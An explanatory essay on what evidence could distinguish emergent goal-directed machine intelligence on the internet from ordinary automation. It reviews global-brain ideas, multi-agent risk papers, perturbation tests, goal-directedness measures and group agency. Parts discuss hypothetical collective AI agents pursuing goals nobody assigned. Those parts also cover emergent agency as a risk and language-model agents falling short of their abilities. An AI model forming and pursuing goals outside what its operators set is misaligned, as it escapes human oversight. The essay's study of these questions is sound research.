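# Detecting emergent machine intelligence in the internet: what evidence would separate it from ordinary automation

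## The hypothesis and its rival explanations

Emergent machine intelligence in the internet is the hypothesis that goal-directed behaviour could arise in a large network of programs without anyone having designed it into the network as a whole. The idea is older than the web, and for most of its history writers treated it as a metaphor or a forecast, but it can in principle be tested. Testing it is difficult because ordinary software already produces much of what an observer would expect to see. Programs compare prices, retry failed connections and arrive at the same website in the same second. Evidence for emergent intelligence would have to be an observation that many simple processes, running side by side, would be unlikely to produce.

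Goal-directedness is how well an observer can predict behaviour by assuming that it serves a certain outcome, including when circumstances change. A program that requests a page every ten minutes, and continues for weeks after the page has gone, has very little goal-directedness. It is scripted automation, which follows the same fixed rules even when circumstances change. A program that searches for the page's new address, or for a copy on another site if that fails, has more. Today it would probably be an AI agent, which chooses its own steps towards a task that someone gave it. Most AI agents run on a language model, which is software that learned to produce text by training on very large amounts of it.

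### From a waking network to a search for one

The idea that computer networks might become intelligent goes back at least to *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), by the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. He described four ways technology might produce an intelligence greater than the human: computers might become "awake"; users might become so closely linked to computers that they count as superhuman; biologists might improve the human mind; or large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a single entity. He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

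The users are easy to overlook in that last scenario. Vinge thought of the internet as a combined human and machine tool, and he said the computer systems of his day would break down without the advice their administrators gave one another on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. Such a network contains intelligence from the start because it includes people, so finding that it solves problems would not show that anything new had emerged.

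The literature on the "global brain" contains the same mixture. Heylighen (2011), in *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, defined the term as a metaphor for the intelligent network that people form together with their computers, stores of knowledge and communication links. Some of the writers in his history saw society as an organism, others wanted a universal encyclopedia, and a third group expected a higher level of consciousness to emerge. Heylighen suspected the third group of wishful thinking. One of its members, the complexity theorist Gottfried Mayer-Kress, had argued that complex systems move to a new level of organisation once they have enough parts, and had compared the brain's 10 billion neurons with the almost 10 billion people on Earth. Heylighen replied that the accepted number of neurons was by then nearer 100 billion. His more important objection was that matching numbers would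 not explain how or why a new level would appear.

*The World-Wide Web as a Super-Brain* (Heylighen and Bollen, 1996) proposed a mechanism for the web to learn from its readers. Links grow stronger when many people follow them and weaker when few do. When a reader goes from page A to page B and on to page C, the system proposes a direct link from A to C and another from B back to A. The rule needs information only about documents at most two steps away. Heylighen and Bollen tested it on a web of words with random connections, and users' choices turned it into a network ordered by meaning.

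The network's order came from a bookkeeping rule and from the people who clicked, though an outsider who saw only the finished network might well suspect a mind at work in it. This is weak emergence, in which a pattern of the whole follows from the parts, but one can derive it only by simulating or observing how the parts interact. Traffic jams and market prices are weakly emergent too. We could therefore infer little about goals from finding such a pattern on the internet.

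The mathematician Ben Goertzel, who founded the Global Brain Group with Heylighen, expected far more. He wrote that a "global Web mind" was coming soon and that the technology of the time was enough to build it. Neither the forecast nor the mechanism included a test that outsiders could use to tell whether such a mind had emerged.

In *The Search for Internet Intelligence* (2011), a post on his blog The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly announced a search that he wanted to undertake with the neuroscientist David Eagleman. Kelly had once roughly estimated that the web's links and transistors equalled the synapses and neurons of a human brain in complexity. He now conceded that complexity alone does not make a mind, and that the internet might be a "mega-toaster", an enormous mechanical process with no interesting emergent properties. He thought a search was unlikely to find anything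 at the time. He invited sceptics to state the minimal proof that would convince them, and he wanted the evidence to be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would count against the claim.

Kelly saw two difficulties. The searcher has to filter out the enormous background of ordinary human intelligence, since people write the messages, choose the links and place the orders that make up the traffic. The searcher also has to define intelligence well enough to recognise it. Kelly thought the second problem was much harder, and that nobody could filter out the human traces without defining intelligence, because they would need to know what should remain.

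Kelly's attempts at a definition show that the familiar signs of intelligence are unreliable here. Animals struggle to survive and gather resources because their ancestors did, but the internet has no such ancestry, so an intelligence in it might be indifferent to being turned off. Memory and anticipation are also poor signs, because engineers had already built both into the network. Google, for example, was completing people's search terms as they typed. Kelly wanted to find some form of selfhood beyond these abilities, but admitted he did not know what it would look like. At first, he would have accepted something on the level of an insect.

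Kelly took his model from SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, in which astronomers record radio signals from the sky and look for any that might be artificial. He pointed out that SETI works without a definition of intelligence. Its researchers look for anomalies, signals that stand out against random or repetitive noise. Any lifelike pattern is remarkable against a lifeless background, but such patterns are normal on the internet. If a long, structured, responsive exchange of messages came from a distant star, hardly any known process would explain it. The same exchange between two servers would have thousands of possible explanations, most of them mundane, so an anomaly online mostly shows that the observer has not yet identified the program or person responsible. Kelly still considered anomalies a fair place to begin, though he thought a search for anomalies alone was not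 ambitious enough.

Goal-directedness partly solves his problem of definition, because it replaces a word about minds with a question about prediction. It doesn't help with the filtering, because people pursue goals too. Filtering has become harder since 2011, because programs that can work their way around an obstacle would have been a curiosity then and are now sold commercially.

Whether the internet is conscious is a separate question from whether it is intelligent. Kelly suggested looking first for a global organism, then for intelligence and only then for consciousness. A system may pursue an outcome through changing circumstances whether or not it experiences anything, and an observer can study that pursuit from outside, but no comparable procedure exists for studying experience. A short answer to readers in the magazine Science Focus notes that the number of devices connected to the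 internet may come to rival the number of neurons in a brain, but concludes that there can be no definitive answer about internet consciousness until researchers learn how to measure consciousness. The philosopher Susan Schneider, who has revived the global brain idea for the age of language models, also separates the two questions. In *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, Schneider (2024) counts a system as "agential" if it acts independently, adapts to threats and operates without continuous human oversight, and she makes no claim that it would feel anything.

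### Why the question became practical

Kelly considered the search a long shot. Since then, AI agents have begun to act online in large numbers, and in 2026 observers recorded them at work on ordinary websites. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) still described groups of advanced agents as relatively rare, although some already traded large financial assets or recommended actions to military commanders. The paper listed "emergent agency" among the risks and divided it into capabilities and goals. Building a mound is a capability of a termite colony that no single termite has. It may be unreasonable to treat one termite as having the goal of building a mound, but assuming that the colony has that goal predicts very well what the colony does.

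Hammond and colleagues offer a hypothetical case closer to the internet, in which the moderation programs of a large social network might together shift users' political views, although each program serves only to raise engagement or remove disliked content. They would attribute a goal to the programs as a group only where doing so helps predict what happens. Emergent agency was the one risk in their report without a case study, because they knew of no example of collective agency among advanced AI agents. The closest example they could cite was a swarm of simple robots, modelled on termites, that built large structures without central coordination.

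Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) that artificial general intelligence, a system able to do any task that people routinely do, may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is generally intelligent. In their example, one agent receives a request for a financial report. It has a second agent find news and company filings, a third extract the figures and a fourth write code to analyse the trend, and then it combines the results. The chain can do something that no member can do alone. They think such a system could develop gradually, or suddenly with a better coordinating program, and that people might not notice in either case.

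Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose signs to watch for. A network of agents would routinely solve tasks beyond any one member, over a wide range of subjects; new collaborations would keep producing new abilities; and stable groups whose members communicate heavily with each other would form inside the larger network. These signs are useful measures of capability but weaker evidence that the group has a goal of its own. In the financial report example, the group has all the capability, but the goal came from whoever asked for the report. Most of the signs also require a map of which agent talks to which, and an outside observer seldom has one. Tomašev and colleagues say their framework concerns a future network, not the present one.

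Schneider gives another reason that these systems are hard to map. One application can serve several overlapping networks, some of them secret, so even specialists may be unable to say where a given system begins and ends. She distinguishes an autonomous global brain, which forms and pursues its own goals, from a "leashed in" one that an organisation controls, and she declines to say whether either exists today. Most of the argument over evidence concerns this distinction, since the two could look much the same from outside.

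### Five explanations of one burst of requests

Suppose the owner of a travel website checks the log and finds 400 visits made within one minute. Each came from a different address and included a search of the site in nearly the same words. At least five explanations are possible.

Scripted automation would be the most ordinary explanation. Hundreds of price-checking programs, written by people who never met, run on the hour because programmers like round numbers. The clock is a shared cause, meaning something, such as a common task, model, operator or event, that makes separate programs act alike without contact between them.

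The human-direction explanation is that a person chose the target and timing of the burst to serve a human purpose. For example, a competitor may have rented 400 machines to copy the site's prices. The explanation applies whether the programs are crude or sophisticated.

The visitors could also be a fleet of AI agents working in parallel without communicating. For example, when an airline strike begins, 400 stranded travellers might each ask an assistant to find another flight. If the assistants run on the same language model, they will tend to pick the same site and phrase the search in the same way. Each agent adapts to what it finds, so the log would contain 400 separate cases of real goal-directed behaviour, but none by the group as a whole.

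A swarm consists of many AI agents that communicate and adjust to one another. Here, one agent finds that the site has seats left and posts the address where the others can read it, and they then visit the site. The coordination is genuine, but the goal may still be one that an operator gave to all of them.

The last possibility is a collective agent, a group whose joint behaviour an observer can predict well by treating the group as one agent with its own goal. The 400 searches would then serve an outcome that is not part of any member's task. For example, the group might maintain a supply of price data that no user requested, even as individual members come and go. Its members might exchange messages exactly as those of a swarm do, but calling the group a collective agent adds the claim that an observer can predict what happens next better from the group's goal than from the members' separate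 tasks and messages.

The log of that one minute is consistent with all five explanations. To learn more, the owner could run a perturbation test, which means changing a system's circumstances to see whether it finds another way to reach the same outcome. For example, the owner could move the search page to a new address.

| Explanation | What the owner would expect after moving the page |
|---|---|
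| Scripted automation | Requests go on arriving at the old address and fail |
| Human direction | Failures at first, then a change in all the programs at once, after a person has noticed |
| Fleet | Many visitors find the new page, each by its own search, often with the same mistakes |
| Swarm | One or a few find it, and the rest arrive soon after without searching |
| Collective agent | As in a swarm; members also swap roles or turn to another site when that keeps up the group's outcome |

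Real cases will be harder to tell apart. A person can use a script to launch a fleet, and agents built on the same model may all find the new page so quickly that they look like a swarm. A good script may also include a rule for moved pages. The test works best when the owner makes several changes, one after another, that no programmer is likely to have foreseen.

Another safeguard is a null model, a simple process that lacks the property sought. An investigator runs it to see whether it produces the same observation. The owner might simulate 400 independent programs that start on the hour with a few seconds' delay. If the simulation produces the same burst, the burst is no evidence of contact between the visitors. Null models are just as necessary for subtler measures such as synergy, the information that several parts carry jointly but none carries alone. A few lines of fixed code can produce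 pure synergy by splitting a secret key into two random-looking halves. Neither half reveals anything about the key, but the two together reveal all of it.

Even a good test can mislead when the thing sought is rare. Suppose an investigator examines a million bursts, ten of which come from collective agents, with a test that catches all ten and wrongly flags one in a hundred of the others. The test will flag about 10,010 bursts, and only about one in a thousand of those will come from a collective agent. Nobody knows what share of bursts on the internet come from collective agents (the base rate), and it may be zero.

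## What behaviour alone can show about goals

Suppose the owner of the travel website moves the search page and the visitors still find it. The owner can now predict their behaviour better by assuming that they want flight prices than by assuming that they repeat a fixed request. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether the owner has discovered a goal or only a convenient way to describe the visitors. More recently, AI researchers have expressed parts of this dispute mathematically.

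### The intentional stance and the lookup table

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we are justified in attributing beliefs and goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it, an approach he called the intentional stance. An observer can also take the physical stance, predicting the system from the laws of physics and what it is made of, or the design stance, predicting it from what its maker built it to do. The design stance is usually the easiest way to predict scripted automation.

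Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, discuss three of Dennett's examples. "It wants to reach the ground" is a poor description of a falling stone because it doesn't explain the curve of the fall, as Newton's laws do. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "if the room is colder than the setting, heat it" and "keep the room near the setting" are about equally simple and lead to the same predictions. For a game-playing computer, a goal is clearly the better description. The network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, can play well without looking ahead. A mechanical description of it would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a good deal. A purely reactive mechanism can therefore be easiest to predict by treating it as having a goal.

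In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett answered the objection that this makes goals a useful fiction. He argued that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every detail, whether or not anyone has found that description. His example was the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule about their neighbours. Certain clusters of cells, called gliders, travel diagonally across the grid. An observer can compute every cell at every step, or can predict that a glider will continue and occasionally be wrong when it hits something. People could even build a chess-playing computer out of such clusters, and anyone who treated it as a chess player could predict its moves with a tiny fraction of the work of computing every cell. Dennett accepted that two observers might find different patterns in the same behaviour, each with its own errors, and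 that there might be no further fact about which was right.

Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself. He imagined programmers who write down every sensible typed conversation of up to an hour. Each time a judge types a sentence, their machine finds a conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. The machine would talk as well as a person, but Block thought it had about as much intelligence as a toaster, because the programmers had done all the thinking in advance.

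Block's argument is about intelligence, and someone who defines goal-directedness by prediction can accept most of it. If the conversations in the table all steered the judge towards buying a holiday, an observer could use that goal to predict the machine's replies, and the goal would have come from the programmers. A complete table would also be impossible to build, because twenty exchanges with a thousand possible messages at each turn already make 10⁶⁰ conversations. A partial table is ordinary software, and many chat programs have used one, but it fails when something happens that its programmers did not list.

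### Why many goals fit the same behaviour

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and researchers often represent a goal as a utility function that the system tries to maximise. We can easily find one that fits any behaviour. For the program that keeps requesting a deleted page, we can assign a value of 1 to each request for that page and 0 to everything else, and the program then pursues its goal perfectly. A flat utility function, which gives every outcome the same value, also fits any behaviour. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) point out in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* that attributing a flat utility function to a system leads to no false predictions, but only because it leads to no predictions with any content.

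An observer must also make some assumption about competence. Someone who loses a chess game may have tried to win and played badly, or may have lost on purpose. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) divides a person's behaviour into a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and a "planner", which turns that reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the resulting policy, the rule that gives an action for each situation.

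"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" proves that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed policy. Collecting more data cannot help, because the result holds even when the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

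The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function together. They then constructed three absurd explanations of a person's behaviour:

- The person has no preferences, and the planner produces exactly what the person does.
- The person always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the person in fact does and 0 for anything else.
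- The person always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the rewards in the previous explanation are reversed.

Any correct explanation has to generate the person's policy, so it cannot be much shorter than the shortest description of that policy. The absurd explanations add only a few lines to that description, so they are close to the minimum length. We also can't use simplicity to tell a goal from its opposite. If we reverse both the reward function and the planner, we get a person who wants the opposite of everything and is systematically bad at getting it. The behaviour is the same, and the description is hardly any longer.

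Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a sensible account of a human being would probably be longer than the absurd ones, because it has to state how strong each bias is and in which situations. They support this by pointing to the complexity of known biases and to people's disagreements over what is rational. They conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that observers cannot get these from observation alone.

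A competent player who wants to win and a perfectly incompetent one who wants to lose make the same moves in every position. This ambiguity is a serious problem for anyone who wants a machine to learn what people want and then act on it. It matters less in a search for goal-directed behaviour, because an observer who only needs to predict the moves need not choose between the two explanations. The observer must still show that some goal, combined with a planner chosen in advance, predicts the moves better than a description without a goal. Fixing the planner is itself an assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

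### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues made this comparison with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. They define a device by a direct mapping from inputs to outputs, and an agent by a goal that it pursues more or less reliably. They give the two hypotheses equal probability at the start, which leads to this formula:

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) ÷ [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

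The probability of the observed behaviour under the "agent" hypothesis is a weighted average of its probability under each agent being considered, and the probability under the "device" hypothesis is calculated the same way. A hypothesis that fits almost any behaviour gives the observed behaviour a low probability, because it spreads its probability over many behaviours that did not occur.

The method was tested on a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device reacts to what is directly in front of it and to its own last move. It assigns one of four moves to each of the 24 combinations of these, which gives about 10¹⁴ possible devices before allowing for random slips. An agent heads for one of the four balloons. At each step it takes a best move with some fixed probability and another move otherwise, and the method averages over all values of that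 probability.

| Movement of the triangle | Result with equal starting probabilities |
|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device; about 4 in a billion for agent |
| Goes straight to a balloon | Agent; about 1 in 1,000 for device |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | Agent; about 1 in 100,000 for device |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device 92%, agent 8% |

The clumsy route is stronger evidence of an agent than the direct one because it ended at a balloon that was hard to reach, and a triangle following a simple reaction rule would be unlikely to get there. In another run the triangle followed the walls, and the rule "turn when there is a wall in front" predicted its path far better than any of the four goals did, even though a person watching might say that it wanted to avoid the walls.

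In the random run, neither hypothesis predicted the moves well. A model that guessed each of the four moves with equal probability would have beaten both, so the 92% means only that "device" was the less bad of two poor explanations. The result also depends on which kinds of agent the observer considers. When the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another, a model of agents with fixed goals did much worse than the device model. Once Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change their goals occasionally, the same movement overwhelmingly favoured the agent explanation.

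Starting with equal probabilities also ignores the base rate. If only one system in 100,000 were an agent, the probability that this system is an agent would be just under 1% even after the straight run to the balloon.

A more technical difficulty, related to Armstrong and Mindermann's, is that the agent explanation can never be much shorter than the best device explanation if the list of devices includes every possible program. Such a list includes programs that work out how to reach a goal and then output the moves. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising programs for their running time as well as their length, which reduces the problem. The distinction between agents and devices is clearest when "device" means something limited, such as a short list of reactions, which is close to what scripted automation means in practice.

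### Moving the target

Observations help distinguish two hypotheses about a program's goal only if the hypotheses assign them different probabilities. For example, a program might step right ten times, towards a target on its right. One hypothesis is that it steps right with probability 0.9 each time, and another is that it steps towards the target with probability 0.9 each time. Both give the ten steps a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. A thousand more steps to the right would not help distinguish the hypotheses if the target were still ahead, because both assign the same probability to each step.

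If the target is then moved to the left and the program steps left ten times, "goes right" gives this a probability of 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion, while "goes to the target" still gives it 0.9¹⁰. The ratio is 9¹⁰, about 3.5 billion. Even if only one program in 100,000 sought targets and all the others went right, the odds would now be roughly 35,000 to one in favour of target-seeking.

The ratio of 3.5 billion to one applies only to the rival we considered. A program that tosses a coin at the start of each run, then takes each step in the chosen direction with probability 0.9, would produce ten steps left with a probability of about 0.17. This is half the figure for the target-seeker, so the run favours target-seeking over this rival by only two to one. Longer runs would not change that ratio. If the target were placed on a randomly chosen side in each of ten separate runs, and the program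 headed for it every time, the ratio would rise to about a thousand to one.

A script may also contain the rule "compare your position with the target's and step that way". It passes every test so far, so the investigator has to change something else, for example by putting a wall in the way. The script gets stuck, while a program that can plan goes around. Jørgensen and colleagues use a demanding version of this idea in their definition of a "non-trivial" agent. Besides responding rationally to its goal, the system must change its policy in response to at least one change in how its surroundings work. If the program's left and right controls were swapped, for example, the script would move away from the target, whereas a program that pursued the target and detected the swap would use the other control. Economists test pricing programs in a similar way, by forcing one to cut its price and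 watching how the others respond.

A system that succeeds in one new situation may fail in the next. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, derived bounds on how accurately an agent's behaviour in an unfamiliar environment can be predicted from its past behaviour alone. They assume that the agent acts on a world model, an internal representation of how its surroundings work, but an unknown program on the internet may not have one.

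### How much a goal adds to prediction

The comparison of agents and devices gives a probability that something is an agent. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) instead ask how strongly a system's behaviour points to a given goal. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), uses entropy, a measure of randomness, to assume as little as possible about how a goal-seeker behaves.

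The calculation starts from a set of decisions and a candidate goal. For each level of success that anyone could achieve, the analyst finds the most random policy that achieves it. These policies are the predictions, one for every level of competence, so a bad pursuer of a goal can still count as a pursuer. The analyst takes whichever of them best predicts the actual decisions and subtracts the score of blind guessing:

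MEG(π) = max over m of E[ Σ ( log m(D | S) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here π is the system's actual policy, and m is one of the maximally random policies. D is a decision, S is what the system can observe when making it, and n is the number of options. The sum runs over all decisions, and E is the average over the behaviour that π produces.

Their example is a mouse that sees a piece of cheese to its left or right, with equal probability, and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction also gives that move a probability of 80%. The average logarithm of the probability it assigns to the mouse's actual move is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or −0.50. Guessing left or right at random gives log 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options, and one that moves at random scores zero.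 A longer series of decisions allows higher scores because each decision can add evidence.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they want to measure how unlikely it is that the mouse's results are an accident, and they note that a minus sign could distinguish avoiding the cheese from seeking it. Doubling all the utilities or adding a constant to them does not change the score. The score is zero for any goal that the system cannot affect.

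Further experiments used a 4-by-10 grid where an agent has to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. As expected, MEG fell as the agent's moves became more random. In a second experiment, the goal grew from one square to as many as four, and MEG for reaching it fell even though the agent still behaved optimally. More policies succeed when the goal is easy, so success is weaker evidence about any one of them. MEG stayed high when it was measured against whichever goal fitted best, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and a narrower goal described this better. An investigator who describes a goal too broadly may therefore miss real goal-directedness.

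Another of their results limits what an observer can learn about ultimate aims. If a system can affect a distant outcome only through an intermediate one, it will appear at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate outcome as towards the distant one. An observer can therefore find evidence of a goal before the distant outcome occurs. But a program that seeks access to a server as an end in itself may look the same, for a long time, as one that needs the server for something else.

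MEG depends heavily on what the analyst chooses to measure. Any system that acts predictably is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, as with the utility function for the deleted page, so the candidate goal has to be something beyond the actions themselves. The score may be misleadingly low if the analyst leaves out the outcome that matters, and it can change when the system moves to a new environment. Nobody can compute MEG from a passive record, because the calculation requires trying other policies in the same environment to see what they would achieve. The website's owner could do that on the site, but not in the rest of the internet.

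### Having a capability and using it

A system may fail to reach a goal because it is incapable or because it makes little effort, and these failures can look identical. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) treats this as a basic problem for behavioural measures. It combines capability tests and changes to the environment with probes that read information from a model's internal activity.

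Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by first measuring what a model can do. They define goal-directedness as

GD = (actual result − random result) ÷ (best result possible with the model's capabilities − random result)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random choices would give an average height of 15 cm, and full use of the model's abilities would give 19 cm. If the model's towers average 17 cm, its score is 0.5, because 17 cm is halfway between the two. A weak model can score 1 if it uses its abilities fully.

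Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, all now old. The models worked in a simulated world of three to five blocks and could measure a block as often as they liked, but every measurement contained a random error. The researchers first gave each model parts of a job, such as estimating one block's height or carrying out a building plan. They used its errors on these parts to simulate how well it would do on the whole job if it performed as well there as on the parts. Some tasks had added obstacles, with a 20% chance that an action would be replaced by a random one and a 20% chance that an irrelevant Wikipedia passage would appear.

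Most models fell short of what they could do. Every one of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only a step towards building something. One wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one once and built a poor tower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. GPT-4o carried out a given plan almost perfectly but did no better than the others when it also had to devise the plan, so it received a lower score. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all the tasks and, with a few exceptions, on a test of whether they would rebuild a fallen tower. Telling a model to "really go for it" closed only part of the gap between its ability and its performance.

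The consistent order is some evidence that the score reflects a stable property of a model rather than an accident of one task, though every task involved stacking blocks. The method assumes that a model makes a full effort on the small jobs. It also measures effort only towards the goal in the instructions, so a model might score badly because it was trained to finish quickly. Both points matter more for an unknown program online, because the observer has no instructions to compare with its behaviour and cannot give it a series of practice exercises. Giving up at the first obstacle is therefore weak evidence that such a program had no goal.

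### Whether there is anything objective to measure

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that none of these methods can measure goal-directedness objectively. Several of its arguments modify the mouse example. If there is no cheese in the grid, all paths are equally good, so a mouse searching for cheese looks the same as one that is wandering. If the cheese is replaced by a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it turns, moving at random looks the same as pursuing the black hole optimally.

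A defender of MEG can accept both cases. When every move leads to the same utility, the most random successful policy predicts moves no better than chance, so the score is zero. MacDermott and colleagues interpret a zero as lack of evidence, not as proof that the goal is absent. We would learn something about the mouse by putting cheese in the grid. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that the result for the black hole depends on how the analyst sets up the model. They are right that counting the route as part of the outcome could change the score, so the analyst has to state and defend that choice.

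The argument about granularity, that any description of a goal can always be made more specific, is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece or any piece, to eat now or to keep for later, or may only want to stop being hungry. An investigator can test some of these differences, for example by swapping the cheese for another kind, but can never test them all. Someone who defends inferring goals from behaviour can reply that a difference that would never show up in any circumstances doesn't affect prediction either. In practice, though, the investigator always stops before testing every difference that could show up, and can claim only that the behaviour serves some outcome within the range the tests covered.

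Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside the system would not remove the difficulty, because different mechanisms can serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained another program to identify a network's task from its raw weights, the fixed numbers it acquires in training. The program did no better than chance. Because the experiment used raw weights, it does not settle whether a probe could find a goal in the activity of a running network.

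Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score reflects how well an observer's chosen model fits a system, and is not a property of the system alone. They are still open to using the measures as practical tools, provided that researchers state their assumptions and keep to suitable settings.

Abel and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, similarly argue that an observer can decide whether a system has the properties of an agent only relative to a frame of reference. The definition they use requires an agent to have a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, be the source of its own actions, have a goal and adapt its behaviour. They use a thermostat as an example. It contains its own target temperature if we draw the boundary around the dial as well as the switch, but if we leave the dial outside, the target belongs to whoever turns it. An observer faces the same choice online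 when deciding whether to count a program's operator as part of the system or part of its environment.

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that this makes agency a property of the perspective, and they would look for it in the mechanism instead. In their scheme, some systems only react, others have a memory but process information by fixed rules, and a third class changes those rules as a result of its own activity. They believe that only the third class can have agency, although belonging to it is not enough. They argue, much as Block does, that a mimic can look like an agent, and that an agent in the wrong circumstances may not look like one, as when the best poker player at the table loses because of bad cards.

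A defender of predictive measures can accept that frames matter. A car's speed also depends on a frame of reference, but once the frame is fixed, anyone with the right instruments gets the same answer. Similarly, two investigators who agree on a system's boundary, the outcomes to record and the rival explanations can check each other's scores. If they choose these after seeing the data, they can make almost anything look purposeful. Fixing them beforehand and then changing the system's circumstances makes it possible to show that a claim that the system has goals is wrong. Kagan and colleagues may still be right that good prediction is not enough for genuine agency, but that is a disagreement about what "agency" should mean.

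The defender has no comparable answer to Rajcic and Søgaard's final example, in which two mice smell the same cheese and watch each other. If one mouse moves away from the cheese, it may have lost the scent or it may be bluffing, and the other has to decide which before it moves. Each mouse's behaviour depends on its guess about the other, so the simple models behind MEG, which treat everything outside a single decision-maker as a passive environment, do not apply. Game theory can handle such cases in principle, but the calculations grow exponentially with the number of decisions and require assumptions about what each mouse knows and whether the two are competing. Visitors to a website may present the same problem if they react to one another.

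## When a group counts as one agent

When visitors to a website react to one another, an investigator may predict their behavior better by treating them as a single agent than by considering each one separately. People already do this with human groups. Someone who reads that a company wants to enter a new market can guess what it will do next without knowing any of its staff. Philosophers have long disagreed about when a group is literally an agent, and some researchers have recently tried to answer this mathematically.

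### When a court disagrees with its judges

In their influential book *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that any agent has states that represent how things are, states that motivate it to bring something about, and a capacity to process both and act on them. A group can meet these conditions even if its members have no beliefs or desires in common. A company might do so with a sales forecast, a target and a procedure for deciding what to do when the two differ.

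Consistency is harder to achieve. An agent cannot reliably act on contradictory beliefs, and a group can contradict itself even when every member is consistent. In List and Pettit's best-known example, three judges have to decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable only if the contract banned a certain act and the defendant did it.

| | Did the contract ban the act? | Did the defendant do it? | Is the defendant liable? |
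|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

In the discursive dilemma, every judge reasons correctly, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. List and Pettit proved that the problem extends well beyond majority voting. No procedure can guarantee a complete and consistent set of answers to connected questions like these if it accepts any consistent opinions from the members, gives all members equal weight, and settles each question by the same rule, using only the members' views on that question.

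The court can avoid inconsistency by voting only on the two premises and deriving the verdict from the results. It would then find the defendant liable, although two of the three judges disagree. Predicting the verdict requires knowing the court's procedure as well as the judges' opinions, and List and Pettit took this as a reason to regard the group as an agent in its own right.

But a programmer could write the court's procedure in three lines of code. The program would count the votes on each premise and combine the results. It would sometimes reach a verdict that most of the voters reject, but it would still be scripted automation. So a network that reaches conclusions few of its members support is organised, but that organisation may or may not serve a goal. Better evidence would be a group that noticed contradictions between its old and new decisions and resolved them in ways nobody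 had written down.

List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, extended the account to AI. He argued that corporations and AI systems can both be goal-directed agents without being human, because the criteria concern what an entity's states do, not what it is made of. He treated consciousness separately, as a still very hypothetical property that might one day give artificial systems a stronger moral status. If he is right, a network of AI agents could itself be an agent, but showing that its members are agents would not establish that the network is one.

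### Memory in a cockpit

*How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (1995), by the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins, describes how an airliner's crew slows the plane down to land. The pilots have to extend the wing flaps in stages and keep above a minimum speed at each stage, and these speeds depend on the aircraft's weight. One pilot looks up the weight and takes the matching card from a booklet. The pilots then slide small markers to the right speeds around the edges of their airspeed dials. After that, neither needs to recall the numbers, because both can see where the needle is relative to the markers. Hutchins concluded that the memory belongs to the system of people, cards and dials, so studying only what happens in the pilots' heads would not reveal how the speeds are remembered.

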